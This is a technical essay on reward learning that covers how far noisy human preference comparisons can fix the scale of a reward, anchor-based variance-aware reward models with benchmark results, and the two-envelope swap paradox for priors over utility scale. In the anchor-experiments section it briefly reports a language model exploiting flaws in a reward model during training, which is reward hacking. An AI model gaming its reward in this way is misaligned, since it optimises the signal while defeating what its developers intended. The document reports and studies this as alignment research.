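When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and when β is very large, she almost always chooses the better option. The log-odds of her choice, ln(P/(1 − P)), equal β times the gap in utility.

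Suppose annotators prefer A to B in 88 per cent of comparisons. The odds are about 7.3 to 1 and the log-odds are about 2, so β times the utility gap between A and B must be about 2.

| Choice precision β | Gap between A and B | Log-odds | Predicted agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 88% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 88% |

Collecting more votes doesn't separate these rows, because votes only narrow down the product of β and the utility difference. The estimated log-odds have a standard error of about 0.3 with 100 votes and about 0.03 with 10,000. Adding options doesn't separate the rows either. If annotators prefer A to C 73 per cent of the time and C to B 73 per cent of the time, each comparison has log-odds of 1, so C's utility lies halfway between those of A and B. But the utilities of A, C and B could be 2, 1 and 0 with β = 1, or 0.5, 0.25 and 0 with β = 4. In general,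 multiplying the utility function by any positive c and dividing β by c leaves every predicted choice unchanged.

The errors do show that C lies halfway, which error-free comparisons between the same three options could not. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes the general point that comparisons with this kind of noise leave less ambiguity about reward than noiseless ones. As β grows, agreement on every pair approaches 100 per cent and the information about relative gaps disappears.

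An observer who already knows an agent's precision, β, can infer the scale of its reward function from its choices. A theorem in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers agents whose probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with the action's value. If β is known, such an agent's behaviour determines its reward function except for two kinds of change. One adds amounts to the rewards at successive steps that cancel along any path, and the other moves reward between the states that might follow an action while keeping the average the same. Doubling every reward is not one of these changes, but only because the theorem takes β as given.

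Engineers usually set β to 1, so the scale of the rewards also reflects the annotators' precision. Knox and colleagues do the same, since scaling the rewards affects noisy choices in the same way as changing β. They mention an exception when the training objective has an additional term, such as a penalty on large rewards, because scaling the rewards could then change the balance between the two terms, while changing β would not.

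### Consistency as a measure of strength

Setting β to 1 defines the unit of reward by how consistently annotators choose. One unit is the gap in reward at which they choose the better response 73 per cent of the time, since σ(1) is about 0.73. This unit works well for predicting votes, but a value-learning agent needs to estimate how much people care, and consistency may not measure that.

The economist Francis Edgeworth made a similar proposal in *Mathematical Psychics* in 1881. His unit was the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can perceive, and he treated these units as equal for everyone. In psychology, a just-noticeable difference is the smallest difference that someone can reliably detect. If "reliably" means 75 per cent of the time, then by the formula above it is ln 3/β, or about 1.1/β. A gap of 2 at β = 1 and a gap of 0.5 at β = 4 are both about 1.8 just-noticeable differences.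 Treating just-noticeable differences as equal for everyone therefore amounts to giving everyone the same β.

The proposal has some appeal, because a difference in pleasure that someone can't detect may not matter to them. Critics object that noticing finer differences doesn't mean feeling more strongly. A wine taster who can tell apart ten steps between the worst bottle and the best would count five times as much as a guest who can tell apart two, although the guest may enjoy good wine just as much. Practice can also increase the number of steps a person can tell apart, and tiredness can reduce it, without changing how much the wine matters to them.

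Annotators' votes raise the same difficulty. Suppose 99 per cent of annotators prefer a reply without a spelling mistake to the same reply with one, but only 55 per cent prefer a reply with the correct drug dose to one with a dangerous dose, because few of them notice the danger. The log-odds are 4.6 and 0.2, so a reward model with β = 1 penalises the spelling mistake about 23 times as heavily as the dangerous dose.

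*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) analyses 31,854 choices by 25 people who saw two rotated bars and had to say which was closer to a target angle. The experimenters controlled how much closer one bar was, with a gap of up to three levels. People chose correctly more often when the gap was larger, so consistency did track the gap when precision was held fixed. But the increase in log-odds per level ranged from 0.45 for one participant to 2.70 for another. At a gap of two levels, these slopes predict 71 per cent and 99.5 per cent correct answers. An engineer who set β to 1 for both participants would infer gaps of 0.9 and 5.4 from the same pair of bars. The task tested perception rather than how much anyone cared, but the results show that two people's consistency can differ sixfold when they judge the same thing.

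Pooling votes from many people adds another ambiguity, because the vote share doesn't show how strongly each person prefers an option. If 60 per cent of votes favour A over B, everyone may be nearly indifferent, or 60 per cent of people may strongly want A while the other 40 per cent strongly want B. A Bradley-Terry model fits a utility gap of 0.4 in either case.

It is also unclear which quantity the gap measures. Knox and colleagues describe two short clips of a car. In one it speeds towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet, and in the other it escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip contains more reward so far, but most people would probably prefer the second. They proposed that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best available ones, and found that regret predicted human preferences better than reward did in a simulated delivery task. They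 also proved that choices based on regret, even without noise, reveal a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. Doubling every reward leaves the best policies unchanged, so the theorem doesn't settle the scale. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of the idea to language models and reports gains on mathematical reasoning and human preference data. If people do judge by regret, a reward model that fits annotators' choices very well may be measuring regret when its designers think it measures reward.

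### Small differences and hidden differences

Xing's paper gives a formal account of the dangerous dose. A comparison can be close to 50–50 because the two options are nearly equal in value, or because a large difference is hard to notice. Write Δ for the difference in value that a person would recognise after considering everything relevant. The log-odds of her choice are then

log-odds = η + β × Δ,

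where β now measures how much attention the comparison receives and can vary from pair to pair. The default η covers influences unrelated to the difference in value, such as the order of the options. In the experiment with the bars, looking at one bar for a second longer went with a rise of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as a whole level of real difference. People may look longer at a bar because they are already inclined to choose it, so the figure does not establish that looking caused the choice.

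The formula comes from the theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of a better decision against the cost of acquiring information. If information costs κ per unit, the solution has this form with β = 1/κ. The result describes choices given the evidence in a particular case, and requires every option to have some chance of being chosen. Xing uses the formula as a simplified model of annotation that the theory motivates but doesn't fully justify.

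Under this model, comparisons alone can't separate value, attention and defaults. For any rewards and any non-negative β, the model fits the votes exactly if each pair's default equals the observed log-odds minus β times the reward gap. Without restrictions on the defaults, the votes don't even show which option is better. For example, if B is better than A by 3, β is 1 and the default favours A by 5, annotators prefer A with log-odds of 2.

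Ruling out defaults establishes which option in each pair has the higher reward, but not how much higher. Suppose the log-odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 fit these numbers if every pair has β = 1. Rewards of 100, 1 and 0 also fit if β is 1/99 for the first pair, 1 for the second and 0.02 for the third. An agent could use a prior to choose between these explanations, but the votes fit both equally well.

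Xing proves a local version of the result with Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of the data changes when a parameter changes. If q is the chance of choosing the first option and η is known, one label's information about Δ and β is the matrix

q(1 − q) × [β², βΔ; βΔ, Δ²],

with a semicolon between its rows. Its determinant is zero, because β² × Δ² equals (βΔ)². There is consequently a direction in which the parameters can move without changing the data to first order: increase Δ by a small percentage and reduce β by the same percentage. Repeating the comparison adds copies of the same matrix, and the sum has the same blind direction.

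Low attention makes labels less informative even when β is known. Suppose there is no default and an analyst only wants to know whether the gap is +δ or −δ, with at most a 5 per cent chance of error in either case. By Xing's bound, she needs at least 4 × 0.9²/(βδ)² labels. This minimum is 324 when βδ is 0.1, and halving β raises it to 1,296.

When β differs between pairs, fitting one reward to each item can also put the items in the wrong order. In Xing's example, A, B and C are really worth 2, 1 and 0. If ε is 0.4, A beats B and C with log-odds of 0.4 each, and B beats C with log-odds of 2. Most people choose the better item in every pair. But the Bradley-Terry model requires the log-odds for A over C to equal the sum of the other two, which is 2.4, so no set of rewards can match all three. For small ε, and with equally many votes on each pair, the fitted rewards are about 2.7ε for A, 3.3ε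 for B and zero for C. B ranks first because people notice its advantage over C so easily. Solving the equations exactly at ε = 0.4 gives the same order.

Such inconsistencies can reveal a problem with a single-reward model. Xing looked for them in 15,001 votes on 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. Contradictions around cycles made up 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5 per cent in simulations where a single score per model was correct. Fewer than 1 per cent of the simulations produced results this large, although the evidence weakened when ties counted as half a win for each side. The votes combine many users and prompts, which can produce cycles without any differences in attention. The test also can't detect a β that is the same for every pair, because a common β only rescales the rewards.

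An engineer needs information beyond the votes to tell a small gap from a hidden one. Response times provided some in the experiment with the bars. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. A single choice carried 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the gap, and the response time carried 0.035 bits. That is still very little per trial. People may also be slow because a comparison is difficult, so an engineer would need a model of response times before converting them into differences in value.

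### Why comparisons can't fix a mean and a standard deviation

Another way to represent disagreement is to let each response have its own noise. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a model that gives each response a mean reward r and a standard deviation s. Whenever someone judges the response, its utility to that person is a draw from a normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation. The chance that response 1 beats response 2 is

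Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Adding a constant to both means leaves the numerator unchanged, and multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number multiplies the numerator and denominator by that number. Neither change affects the win probability, so comparisons can't determine the offset or the scale. For example, the first response wins 76 per cent of the time if the means are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 1. It wins equally often if the means are 15 and 5 and both standard deviations are 10.

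A standard Bradley-Terry model fixes the amount of noise in advance, so only the offset remains undetermined. The Gaussian model estimates the noise, which shows that the usual scale depends on an assumption about noise.

### Two anchors

Fang and colleagues supply the missing information with anchors. They suppose that someone also judges individual responses against two fixed thresholds, such as "acceptable" and "good". If a threshold has the value τ, a response exceeds it with probability Φ((r − τ)/s). Two thresholds therefore give two equations for the two unknowns, r and s.

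Set the lower threshold to 0 and the upper one to 1. Suppose a response exceeds the lower threshold 84 per cent of the time and the upper one 50 per cent of the time. A standard normal variable is below 1 with probability 0.84 and below 0 with probability 0.50, so

(r − 0)/s = 1 and (r − 1)/s = 0.

The second equation gives r = 1, and the first then gives s = 1. In general, let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals the two observed frequencies. Subtracting one equation from the other gives s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂), and then r = τ₁ + s × z₁. The solution is unique if the thresholds differ and s is positive. The argument uses no comparisons, although they can make the estimates more precise.

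A single threshold fixes the offset of the utilities but not their scale. If a response exceeds a threshold of 0 in 84 per cent of cases, its mean could be 1 with a standard deviation of 1, or 10 with a standard deviation of 10. Adding comparisons doesn't help, because multiplying every standard deviation and every mean's distance from the threshold by the same factor changes neither the threshold data nor the comparisons.

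The second threshold fixes the scale because the designer chose the distance between the thresholds. If the designer had placed them at 0 and 10, the same answers would have given a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10.

The method assumes that the thresholds stay fixed, that the normal distribution is right, and that judgements against a threshold have the same noise as comparisons. The thresholds also need to be far enough apart. In the example, if the first frequency were 82 or 86 per cent instead of 84, the estimated standard deviation would be 1.09 or 0.93. If the lower threshold were 0.9, the same response would exceed it 54 per cent of the time, and measuring that frequency as 52 or 56 per cent would change the estimate to 2.0 or 0.66. Thresholds that nearly every response passes or fails are also uninformative.

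With further assumptions about smoothness and sampling, Fang and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true means and standard deviations as both datasets grow. Shifting or rescaling the model does not change a loss based only on comparisons. The anchor loss rises at least in proportion to the squared error in the mean and in the logarithm of the standard deviation, so adding it fixes the model's shift and scale. The smaller dataset limits the accuracy of the estimates.

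### Experiments with anchors

Fang and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data, where they knew every true mean and standard deviation. They represented prompts and responses as lists of ten random numbers and generated 10,000 training examples, with standard deviations between 0.01 and 3. Across 20 random seeds, the two-anchor model did better overall than a Bradley-Terry model and a Gaussian model without anchors. It still did better than the Gaussian model after they corrupted 40 per cent of the anchor labels. They mainly measured recovery by the correlation between estimated and true values, which would not change if every estimate were ten times too large. They also report that, in a separate check, the two-anchor model recovered both the means and the variances, while the models without anchors did not.

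They then trained reward models based on Llama 3 language models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They obtained threshold judgements, which existing preference datasets lack, from an existing reward model called Skywork and two DeepSeek language models. The DeepSeek models scored each response from 1 to 10 on six qualities, such as accuracy and clarity. Fang and colleagues combined the six scores into one and placed the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the training scores. The table shows some results on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model prefers the better of two responses.

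| Training data and model size | Bradley-Terry | Gaussian, no anchors | Skywork anchors | DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1 billion | 44.7% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 58.6% |
| MultiPref, 3 billion | 71.7% | 73.2% | 82.1% | 80.4% |
| MultiPref, 8 billion | 72.6% | 78.3% | 82.9% | 83.1% |
| HelpSteer3, 3 billion | 79.4% | 78.7% | 82.7% | 83.8% |
| HelpSteer2, 8 billion | 87.1% | 88.2% | 88.0% | 87.6% |
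| PersonalLLM, 1 billion | 71.3% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 70.3% |

The gains are large on MultiPref and small or absent in the last two rows. On PPE-P, a test based on human preferences, the 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref scored 56.3 per cent with Skywork anchors, below the Bradley-Terry model's 59.3 per cent.

These results don't show whether anchors recovered the right scale. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by ten would leave every score in the table unchanged, because it would change neither the order of any two responses nor the predicted probability that one beats the other. The improvement must come from something else the anchors contributed, most likely the knowledge of the models that supplied them. Skywork by itself scores 93.1 per cent on RewardBench. But the student models did not simply copy their teachers, because three of the models in the table that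 learned from DeepSeek-V4-Flash's anchors score higher than its own 81.7 per cent.

Fang and colleagues also used the reward models to train a small language model. When trained with the Gaussian model without anchors, the language model soon exploited flaws in the reward, while training with the two-anchor models remained stable. Scale can matter in such training when the penalty for moving away from the starting policy has a fixed coefficient, which was 0.02 here. But the anchored reward models were also better at ranking responses, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

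### Whether two anchors are worth the same

The thresholds in these experiments came from each machine's own scores, so a reward model with Skywork anchors uses Skywork's units and one with DeepSeek anchors uses DeepSeek's. Both scales can be well defined even if one Skywork unit counts for more or less than one DeepSeek unit.

The same is true of people. Two annotators may each judge a response to be above "acceptable" 84 per cent of the time and above "good" 50 per cent of the time. Both then have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, even if the step from acceptable to good matters a great deal to one of them and hardly at all to the other, because that difference doesn't affect their answers.

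For an agent with several hypotheses, the choice of anchors can determine the decision. In the booking example, the time function gives 10 to the train, 6 to the bus and 0 to staying at home, while the money function gives 2, 5 and 0. Each function has a probability of one half. If the designer sets staying at home to 0 and the bus to 1 in both functions, the train is worth 1.67 under the time function and 0.4 under the money function. Its average of 1.03 is higher than the bus's 1, so the assistant books the train. If the designer instead sets staying at home to 0 and the train to 1, the bus is worth 0.6 and 2.5. Its average of 1.55 is higher than the train's 1, so the assistant books the bus. Both sets of anchors fit every choice the traveller could make under either hypothesis. To prefer one set, the designer needs a reason to think that the gap between its two anchor outcomes matters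 equally whichever hypothesis is true.

### Checklist for a reviewer

The table applies to one person or one hypothesis at a time. None of these kinds of feedback determines the exchange rate between the utility scales of two people or two hypotheses.

| Feedback | Offset | Scale | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free choices between outcomes | No | No, only the order of outcomes | None to measure |
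| Error-free choices between gambles | No | No, only ratios of differences | None to measure |
| Noisy comparisons with one unknown β | No | Only relative to the noise | Only relative to the scale |
| Noisy comparisons with β set to 1 | No | Yes, in units of consistency | Fixed by assumption |
| Noisy comparisons with unknown β and default for each pair | No | No, and not even the order | No |
| Noisy comparisons and one threshold | Yes | Only relative to the noise | Only relative to the scale |
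| Judgements against two thresholds | Yes | Yes, in units of the declared distance between them | Yes, in the same units |

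## Testing a prior over scale for the swap paradox

If a designer has a common unit for an agent's candidate utility functions but doesn't know how large each function's values are in that unit, the agent can use a prior to average over the possible scales. Without a common unit, the designer needs a normalisation rule instead. Some proper priors over scale produce the swap paradox, and others give most of the weight in a decision to whichever hypothesis the designer knows least about. Both effects come from the probability that the prior assigns to very large scales.

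### Loudness when the scale is unknown

Write pₘ for the probability of candidate m, Sₘ for its unknown scale and vₘ for the version of its utility function that runs from 0 to 1. The expected utility of an option x is

EU(x) = Σₘ pₘ × E[Sₘ × vₘ(x)],

where each average assumes that candidate m is right. If the scale is independent of how well the option turns out, the average of the product is the product of the averages, so

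EU(x) = Σₘ pₘ × E[Sₘ] × E[vₘ(x)].

A risk-neutral agent, which ranks options by expected utility alone, needs only the mean scale of each candidate utility function. A candidate's loudness is its probability times its mean scale, divided by the sum of these products over all candidates. The mean is not enough if an option tends to do best when the scale is large, or if the agent can learn more about the scale before it acts.

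A quantity has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm is normally distributed, and its spread σ is the standard deviation of that logarithm. Suppose a designer gives two hypotheses a probability of one half each and treats their scales as lognormal with a median of 1, but σ is 0.5 for the first and ln 10, or about 2.3, for the second. The first scale then has about a two-thirds chance of lying between 0.6 and 1.6, and the second has the same chance of lying between 0.1 and 10. The mean of a lognormal quantity is its median times e^(σ²/2), which is 1.13 for the first scale and 14.2 for the second. The second hypothesis therefore has a loudness of 14.2/(1.13 + 14.2), or about 93 per cent.

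The designer doesn't think the second hypothesis is more probable, and thinks its scale is as likely to be below 1 as above it. The hypothesis is loud because its scale could be very large: values above 100 have a probability of only 2.3 per cent but contribute 62 per cent of the mean. If the designer rules them out, the mean falls to 5.5 and the hypothesis's loudness to 83 per cent. An agent that maximises expected utility should accept the 93 per cent figure if the prior expresses what its designer believes. But a designer who chose a wide spread only to express ignorance has, in effect, decided that the agent will follow the second hypothesis in most disagreements.

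If only one candidate has an infinite mean scale, it outweighs all the others, however improbable it is. If two candidates have infinite means, their loudnesses are infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined, so the agent can't compare options on which the two disagree.

### Equal chances at every value

The swap paradox can arise when an agent learns what one option is worth. Suppose there are two equally probable hypotheses, one in which option A is worth s and option B is worth 2s, and one in which the values are reversed. The scale s is unknown and has the same prior under both hypotheses. This is the envelope problem with s as the smaller amount. Now suppose the agent learns that A is worth 16, so B must be worth either 32 or 8. If each has a probability of one half, B's expected value is 20 and the agent should swap A for B. All these values are in the same unit, so the calculation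 avoids the mistake of using A as a unit while its value varies.

The mistake, if there is one, must be in the probabilities. To see whether doubling and halving can be equally likely at every value, let wₙ be the prior probability that the smaller amount is 2ⁿ, for every integer n. The agent can hold 2ⁿ in two ways. Either the smaller amount is 2ⁿ and the agent holds it, with probability wₙ/2, or the smaller amount is 2ⁿ⁻¹ and the agent holds the larger one, with probability wₙ₋₁/2. Doubling and halving are therefore equally likely only if wₙ = wₙ₋₁. If this is true for every n, all the weights are equal, and infinitely many equal weights add up to zero or infinity, not one. So no proper prior can make doubling and halving equally likely whichever value the agent learns. Norton (1998), in *When the Sum of Our Expectations Fails Us*, derives the same condition for envelopes that contain $1,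 $2, $4 and so on without limit.

The argument also covers amounts that aren't powers of two. If wₙ is the probability that the smaller amount is at least 2ⁿ but less than 2ⁿ⁺¹, the same algebra makes all the wₙ equal. This version appears in an encyclopedia article that Gerville-Réache (2014) reprinted with critical notes in *Why do we change whatever amount we found in the first envelope*. He rejected its conclusion because he thought that someone who opens an envelope and finds $20 doesn't need probabilities for every other amount it might have contained, and can reasonably treat $10 and $40 as equally likely. On his view, it is rational to swap whatever the amount, but only after looking. That may be enough for someone who opens one envelope once, but a designer has to decide in advance what the agent will believe if it learns 20, 40, or any other value. Treating half and double as equally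 likely at every value requires equal weights, which no proper prior can have.

One well-known improper prior has this property. The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued that someone who is ignorant of a scale should assign the same prior whether they measure in pounds or pence. The weight between 1 and 2 must then equal the weight between 100 and 200, and only a density proportional to 1/s meets this condition for every change of unit. Under 1/s, every doubling has the same weight, ln 2, so an agent that learns the value of one option always expects the other to be worth 1.25 times as much. The total weight is infinite because the scale can be doubled or halved without limit. A designer who chooses 1/s to avoid favouring any scale therefore makes every step of the original argument for swapping valid, except the assumption that such probabilities exist.

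Cutting the prior off at both ends makes it proper. Suppose the smaller amount is equally likely to be 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512. An agent that holds anything from 2 to 512 expects to gain 25 per cent by swapping, and one that holds 1 is certain to gain 1. These cases have a combined probability of 19/20 and contribute 25.6 to the average gain from always swapping. In the remaining case the agent holds 1,024 and loses 512, which subtracts 512/20 = 25.6, so always swapping gains nothing on average.

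*The two envelopes probability paradox* (2012) finds the same cancellation when the smaller amount is spread evenly between 0 and a maximum L. An agent that holds less than L expects the other option to be worth 1.5 times as much. This is higher than 1.25 because an even spread puts twice as much probability between 16 and 32 as between 8 and 16, which makes a held amount more likely to be the smaller one. An agent that holds more than L must have the larger amount and loses half of it by swapping. Averaged over all cases, the gain from swapping below L and the loss from swapping above it are both 3L/16. Raising L increases both equally, so a designer can't get rid of the loss by choosing a very high maximum.

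### Broome's prior

A proper prior can't make doubling and halving equally likely at every value, but the argument for swapping doesn't depend on equal chances. Doubling an amount adds twice as much as halving it removes, so swapping increases the expected amount whenever the chance of doubling is above one third.

Let the smaller amount be 2ⁿ with probability (1 − q)qⁿ, for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, where q is between 0 and 1. The probabilities sum to one, and each is q times the one before. If the agent holds 2ⁿ and n is at least 1, the chances that this is the larger or the smaller amount are in the ratio qⁿ⁻¹ to qⁿ. The other option is therefore worth half as much with probability 1/(1 + q) and twice as much with probability q/(1 + q), so its expected value is

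(½ + 2q)/(1 + q)

times the amount held. This factor exceeds 1 when q is above one half. An agent that holds 1 should always swap, because the other option must be worth 2.

| q | Mean of the smaller amount | Expected value of the other option, as a multiple of any amount held above 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3 | 0.93 | Keep |
| 1/2 | Infinite | 1 | Indifferent |
| 2/3 | Infinite | 1.1 | Swap |

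The mean is the sum of (1 − q)(2q)ⁿ over all n. The terms shrink only if q is below one half, in which case the sum is (1 − q)/(1 − 2q). Otherwise the sum is infinite.

The last row is the standard example of a paradoxical prior. In *The two-envelope paradox*, Broome (1995) used proper priors of this kind to show that the paradox can arise even for someone who has prior probabilities for the sums of money. With q = 2/3, an agent that holds 8 thinks the other option is worth 4 with probability 3/5 and 16 with probability 2/5. The other option's expected value is 8.8, so the agent swaps although it will probably lose. The same happens at 16, 32 and every later value. Norton worked with the whole family of priors and thought that the mathematician E. Linzer had used what seems to be the same prior a year before Broome.

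### Why a finite mean prevents the paradox

The table suggests that the paradox needs an infinite mean, and this is true of every prior. Let A and B be the values of the two options. Before the agent learns anything, they have the same distribution and so the same mean. Suppose the agent would want to swap whatever it learned about A, so that E[B | A = a] is greater than a for every possible a. Averaging both sides over the possible values of A gives

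E[B] = E[E[B | A]] > E[A].

This contradicts the fact that the means are equal, if they are finite. If both are infinite, averaging shows only that infinity is at least as great as infinity, which is not a contradiction. The proof doesn't depend on the ratio of 2 or on any particular prior. Norton proves the result for any game that treats two actions with non-negative payoffs symmetrically.

Clark and Shackel, in *The Two-envelope Paradox*, give a proof for powers of two that shows what happens to the expected gains from swapping. If an agent swaps only when it holds 2ᵏ or less, its average gain is 2ᵏ times half the probability that the smaller amount is 2ᵏ. The gains and losses from pairs with a smaller amount below 2ᵏ cancel, because the agent swaps whichever amount it holds and the two cases are equally likely. When the mean is finite, the average gain shrinks to zero as k grows. For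 q = 0.4 it starts at 0.3, because the agent holds 1 with probability 0.3 and gains 1 by swapping. It then falls by a fifth each time the cutoff doubles, as small expected losses at 2, 4, 8 and beyond offset the initial gain.

When the prior has a finite mean, the theorem rules out a recommendation to swap at every value, but an agent may still do better by swapping at some values. With q = 0.4, for example, the agent should swap if it holds 1 and keep anything larger, which is a sensible use of what it has learned.

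An infinite mean does not guarantee the paradox. When q is one half, the mean is infinite but the agent is indifferent at every value above 1. Clark and Shackel also give a prior in which the smaller amount is 2ⁿ with probability (½)ⁿ⁻¹/(n + 1) for n of 1 or more, and 1 with the remaining probability, about 0.23. Its mean is infinite, but each weight from n = 2 onwards is less than half the one before, so an agent that holds 4 or more keeps it. A reviewer who finds an infinite mean should therefore compare successive weights to check for the paradox.

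### What to do under a paradoxical prior

Under Broome's prior, an agent expects to gain by swapping at every value, yet it can't gain by exchanging A for B before it learns anything, since the two have the same distribution. Norton explains this by writing the average gain as a sum over all the cases. The pair of 1 and 2 brings a gain of 1 with probability 1/6 and a loss of 1 with the same probability. The pair of 2 and 4 brings a gain or loss of 2, each with probability 1/9. Continuing in this way gives

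1/6 − 1/6 + 2/9 − 2/9 + 8/27 − 8/27 + …

The terms grow, so the series has no sum, but grouping them can make it appear to have one. Grouping each gain with the equal loss gives zero. The argument for swapping groups the terms by the value of A, which gives 1/6 + (2/9 − 1/6) + (8/27 − 2/9) and so on, and this grows without limit. The argument for swapping back groups them by the value of B, which makes every group negative. Repeated trials don't settle the matter, because the average gain never converges. For any bound, the chance that the average lies outside it exceeds one half after enough trials.

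Clark and Shackel argue that infinite averages don't justify ignoring the problem, because the average gain can be finite even when the average value of each option isn't. In one of their examples, the smaller amount is 1 with probability 1/6, and the probability of 2ⁿ is (¼)ⁿ plus half the probability of 2ⁿ⁻¹. Swapping looks favourable at every value, and the expected gain, averaged over the values of A, is 7/12. Averaging over the values of B instead gives a loss of 7/12. They conclude that the right method is to average over the pairs of amounts, because only this grouping treats the two options alike, and that average is always zero.

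They also describe a case with the same numbers in which swapping is right. Someone first draws A from the same distribution as in the example, then sets B to half or double A with the same chances as before. The procedure no longer treats the options alike, and an agent that holds A gains 7/12 on average by taking B, although both still have infinite means. How the values arose therefore matters as well as their probabilities. Tyler (2014), in *The Two-Envelope Problem*, lists five procedures a host might follow and argues that a player needs to know which one the host followed. In one, the host gives the player an envelope and then puts half or double its amount in another. If halving and doubling are equally likely, the player should swap without looking. Tomasik's example with a known human firing rate and an unknown elephant firing rate has this form.

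Norton disagrees with Clark and Shackel about whether a player who has seen the amount should swap. Norton holds that a player who finds $16 should swap, because in a long run of games that begin with $16 the average gain under Broome's prior is $1.60. Clark and Shackel reply that a policy of swapping does no good over all games, so it would be rational to ignore the amount. But an agent can do better than always swapping or never swapping by setting a limit. If it swaps when it holds 512 or less and keeps anything larger, its average gain is 512 times half of 1/3 × (2/3)⁹, or about 2.2. This average is stable, because no single swap can gain more than 512 or lose more than 256. Raising the limit to 1,024 increases the gain to 3.0, and each further doubling increases it by another third. Norton's advice is right for any value up to the limit, but a paradoxical prior doesn't determine what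 the limit should be, because a higher limit always gains more and having no limit gains nothing.

Ackermans counts five versions of the argument from infinite averages. One contains a mathematical error, and the other four use questionable decision rules. One such rule is to take an action whenever its expected gain is positive in every case. This rule is harmless when the averages are finite, so a designer has a practical reason to check that they are.

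### Common priors for a scale

A reviewer can test a prior without calculating its mean. Let f be the prior density of the smaller amount s. An agent that learns it holds a has the smaller amount with weight ½f(a) and the larger with weight ¼f(a/2). (The second weight has an extra factor of one half because doubling s spreads the same probability over an interval twice as long.) Swapping gains a in the first case and loses a/2 in the second, so it pays if ½f(a) × a is greater than ¼f(a/2) × a/2. This is the same as

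a² × f(a) > (a/2)² × f(a/2).

The reviewer therefore checks whether s²f(s) is larger at a than at a/2. If s²f(s) always increases with s, the agent wants to swap at every value. If the options differ by a factor of r instead of 2, the reviewer compares a with a/r. For a prior on powers of two, the equivalent test is whether each weight is more than half the previous one.

The table applies this test to some common priors. A gamma prior has density proportional to sᵏ⁻¹e^(−λs). Under a Pareto prior, the chance that the scale exceeds s is (m/s)^α for any s above the minimum m, so a smaller α means a thicker tail. The half-Cauchy prior, a common default for unknown scales in statistics, has density 2/(π(1 + s²)).

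| Prior for the scale s | Mean | Values at which the agent swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Even from 0 to L | L/2 | Below L |
| Gamma | k/λ | Below 2(k + 1) ln 2/λ |
| Lognormal with median m | m × e^(σ²/2) | Below √2 × m × e^(σ²) |
| Pareto, α above 1 | αm/(α − 1) | Below 2m |
| Pareto, α = 1 | Infinite | Below 2m, then indifferent |
| Pareto, α below 1 | Infinite | All |
| Half-Cauchy | Infinite | All |
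| 1/(1 + s)² | Infinite | All |
| 1/s (improper) | Infinite | All |

The Pareto rows match the family of powers of two, because each doubling of s multiplies the chance of exceeding s by 2^(−α), which corresponds to q. Setting α = 1 corresponds to q = 1/2, and Broome's prior has an α of about 0.58. The density 1/(1 + s)² is Broome's example for amounts that can take any positive value.

The half-Cauchy prior is easy to choose by mistake because its median is 1 and it doesn't look extreme. An agent that holds 1 expects the other option to be worth 1.33, and one that holds 10 expects 10.1. The expected gain from swapping keeps shrinking at larger values but never disappears. Clark and Shackel calculate that the average expected gain is ln 4/(2π), or about 0.22, so this prior produces the paradox with a finite average gain.

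The lognormal prior passes the test whatever its spread, but it can come close to failing. With a median of 1 and a spread of ln 10, the agent swaps at every value up to about 284, and it learns of a larger value only about 1.1 per cent of the time. A reviewer who tried a hundred random cases would expect to see it keep its option about once. Swapping at those larger values would lose enough on average to cancel all the gains from swapping at smaller ones, as the theorem requires. With a spread of 0.5, the agent keeps anything worth more than 1.8. A reviewer should therefore ask for the mean, the value at which swapping stops, and the probability of exceeding that value.

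### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to cap utility. Capped utility has a finite mean under any proper prior, so the agent can't want to swap at every value. Norton mentions this kind of solution, in which a non-linear utility function makes the sum of gains converge. Suppose utility is capped at 100 under Broome's prior. An agent that holds 64 expects the other option to be worth 0.6 × 32 + 0.4 × 100 = 59.2, so it keeps what it has, though it would still swap at 32 and below.

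The ceiling must apply to utility in the common unit, after multiplication by the scale. Bounding each candidate function is not enough. A function that runs from 0 to 1 stays bounded when multiplied by any fixed number, but if the multiplier follows Broome's prior, the average is still infinite.

A ceiling also distorts the preferences the agent was supposed to learn. Suppose a person's true utility function gives 80 to one outcome, 200 to another and 0 to a third. She would rather have an even chance of the second or third than be sure of the first, because the gamble's expected utility is 100. An agent with a ceiling of 100 counts the 200 as 100, so it values the gamble at only 50 and refuses it on her behalf. It is also indifferent between outcomes worth 120 and 200, even when it knows the scale exactly. Raising the ceiling reduces these errors but brings back more swapping. With a ceiling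 of 1,000, the agent swaps at every value up to 512.

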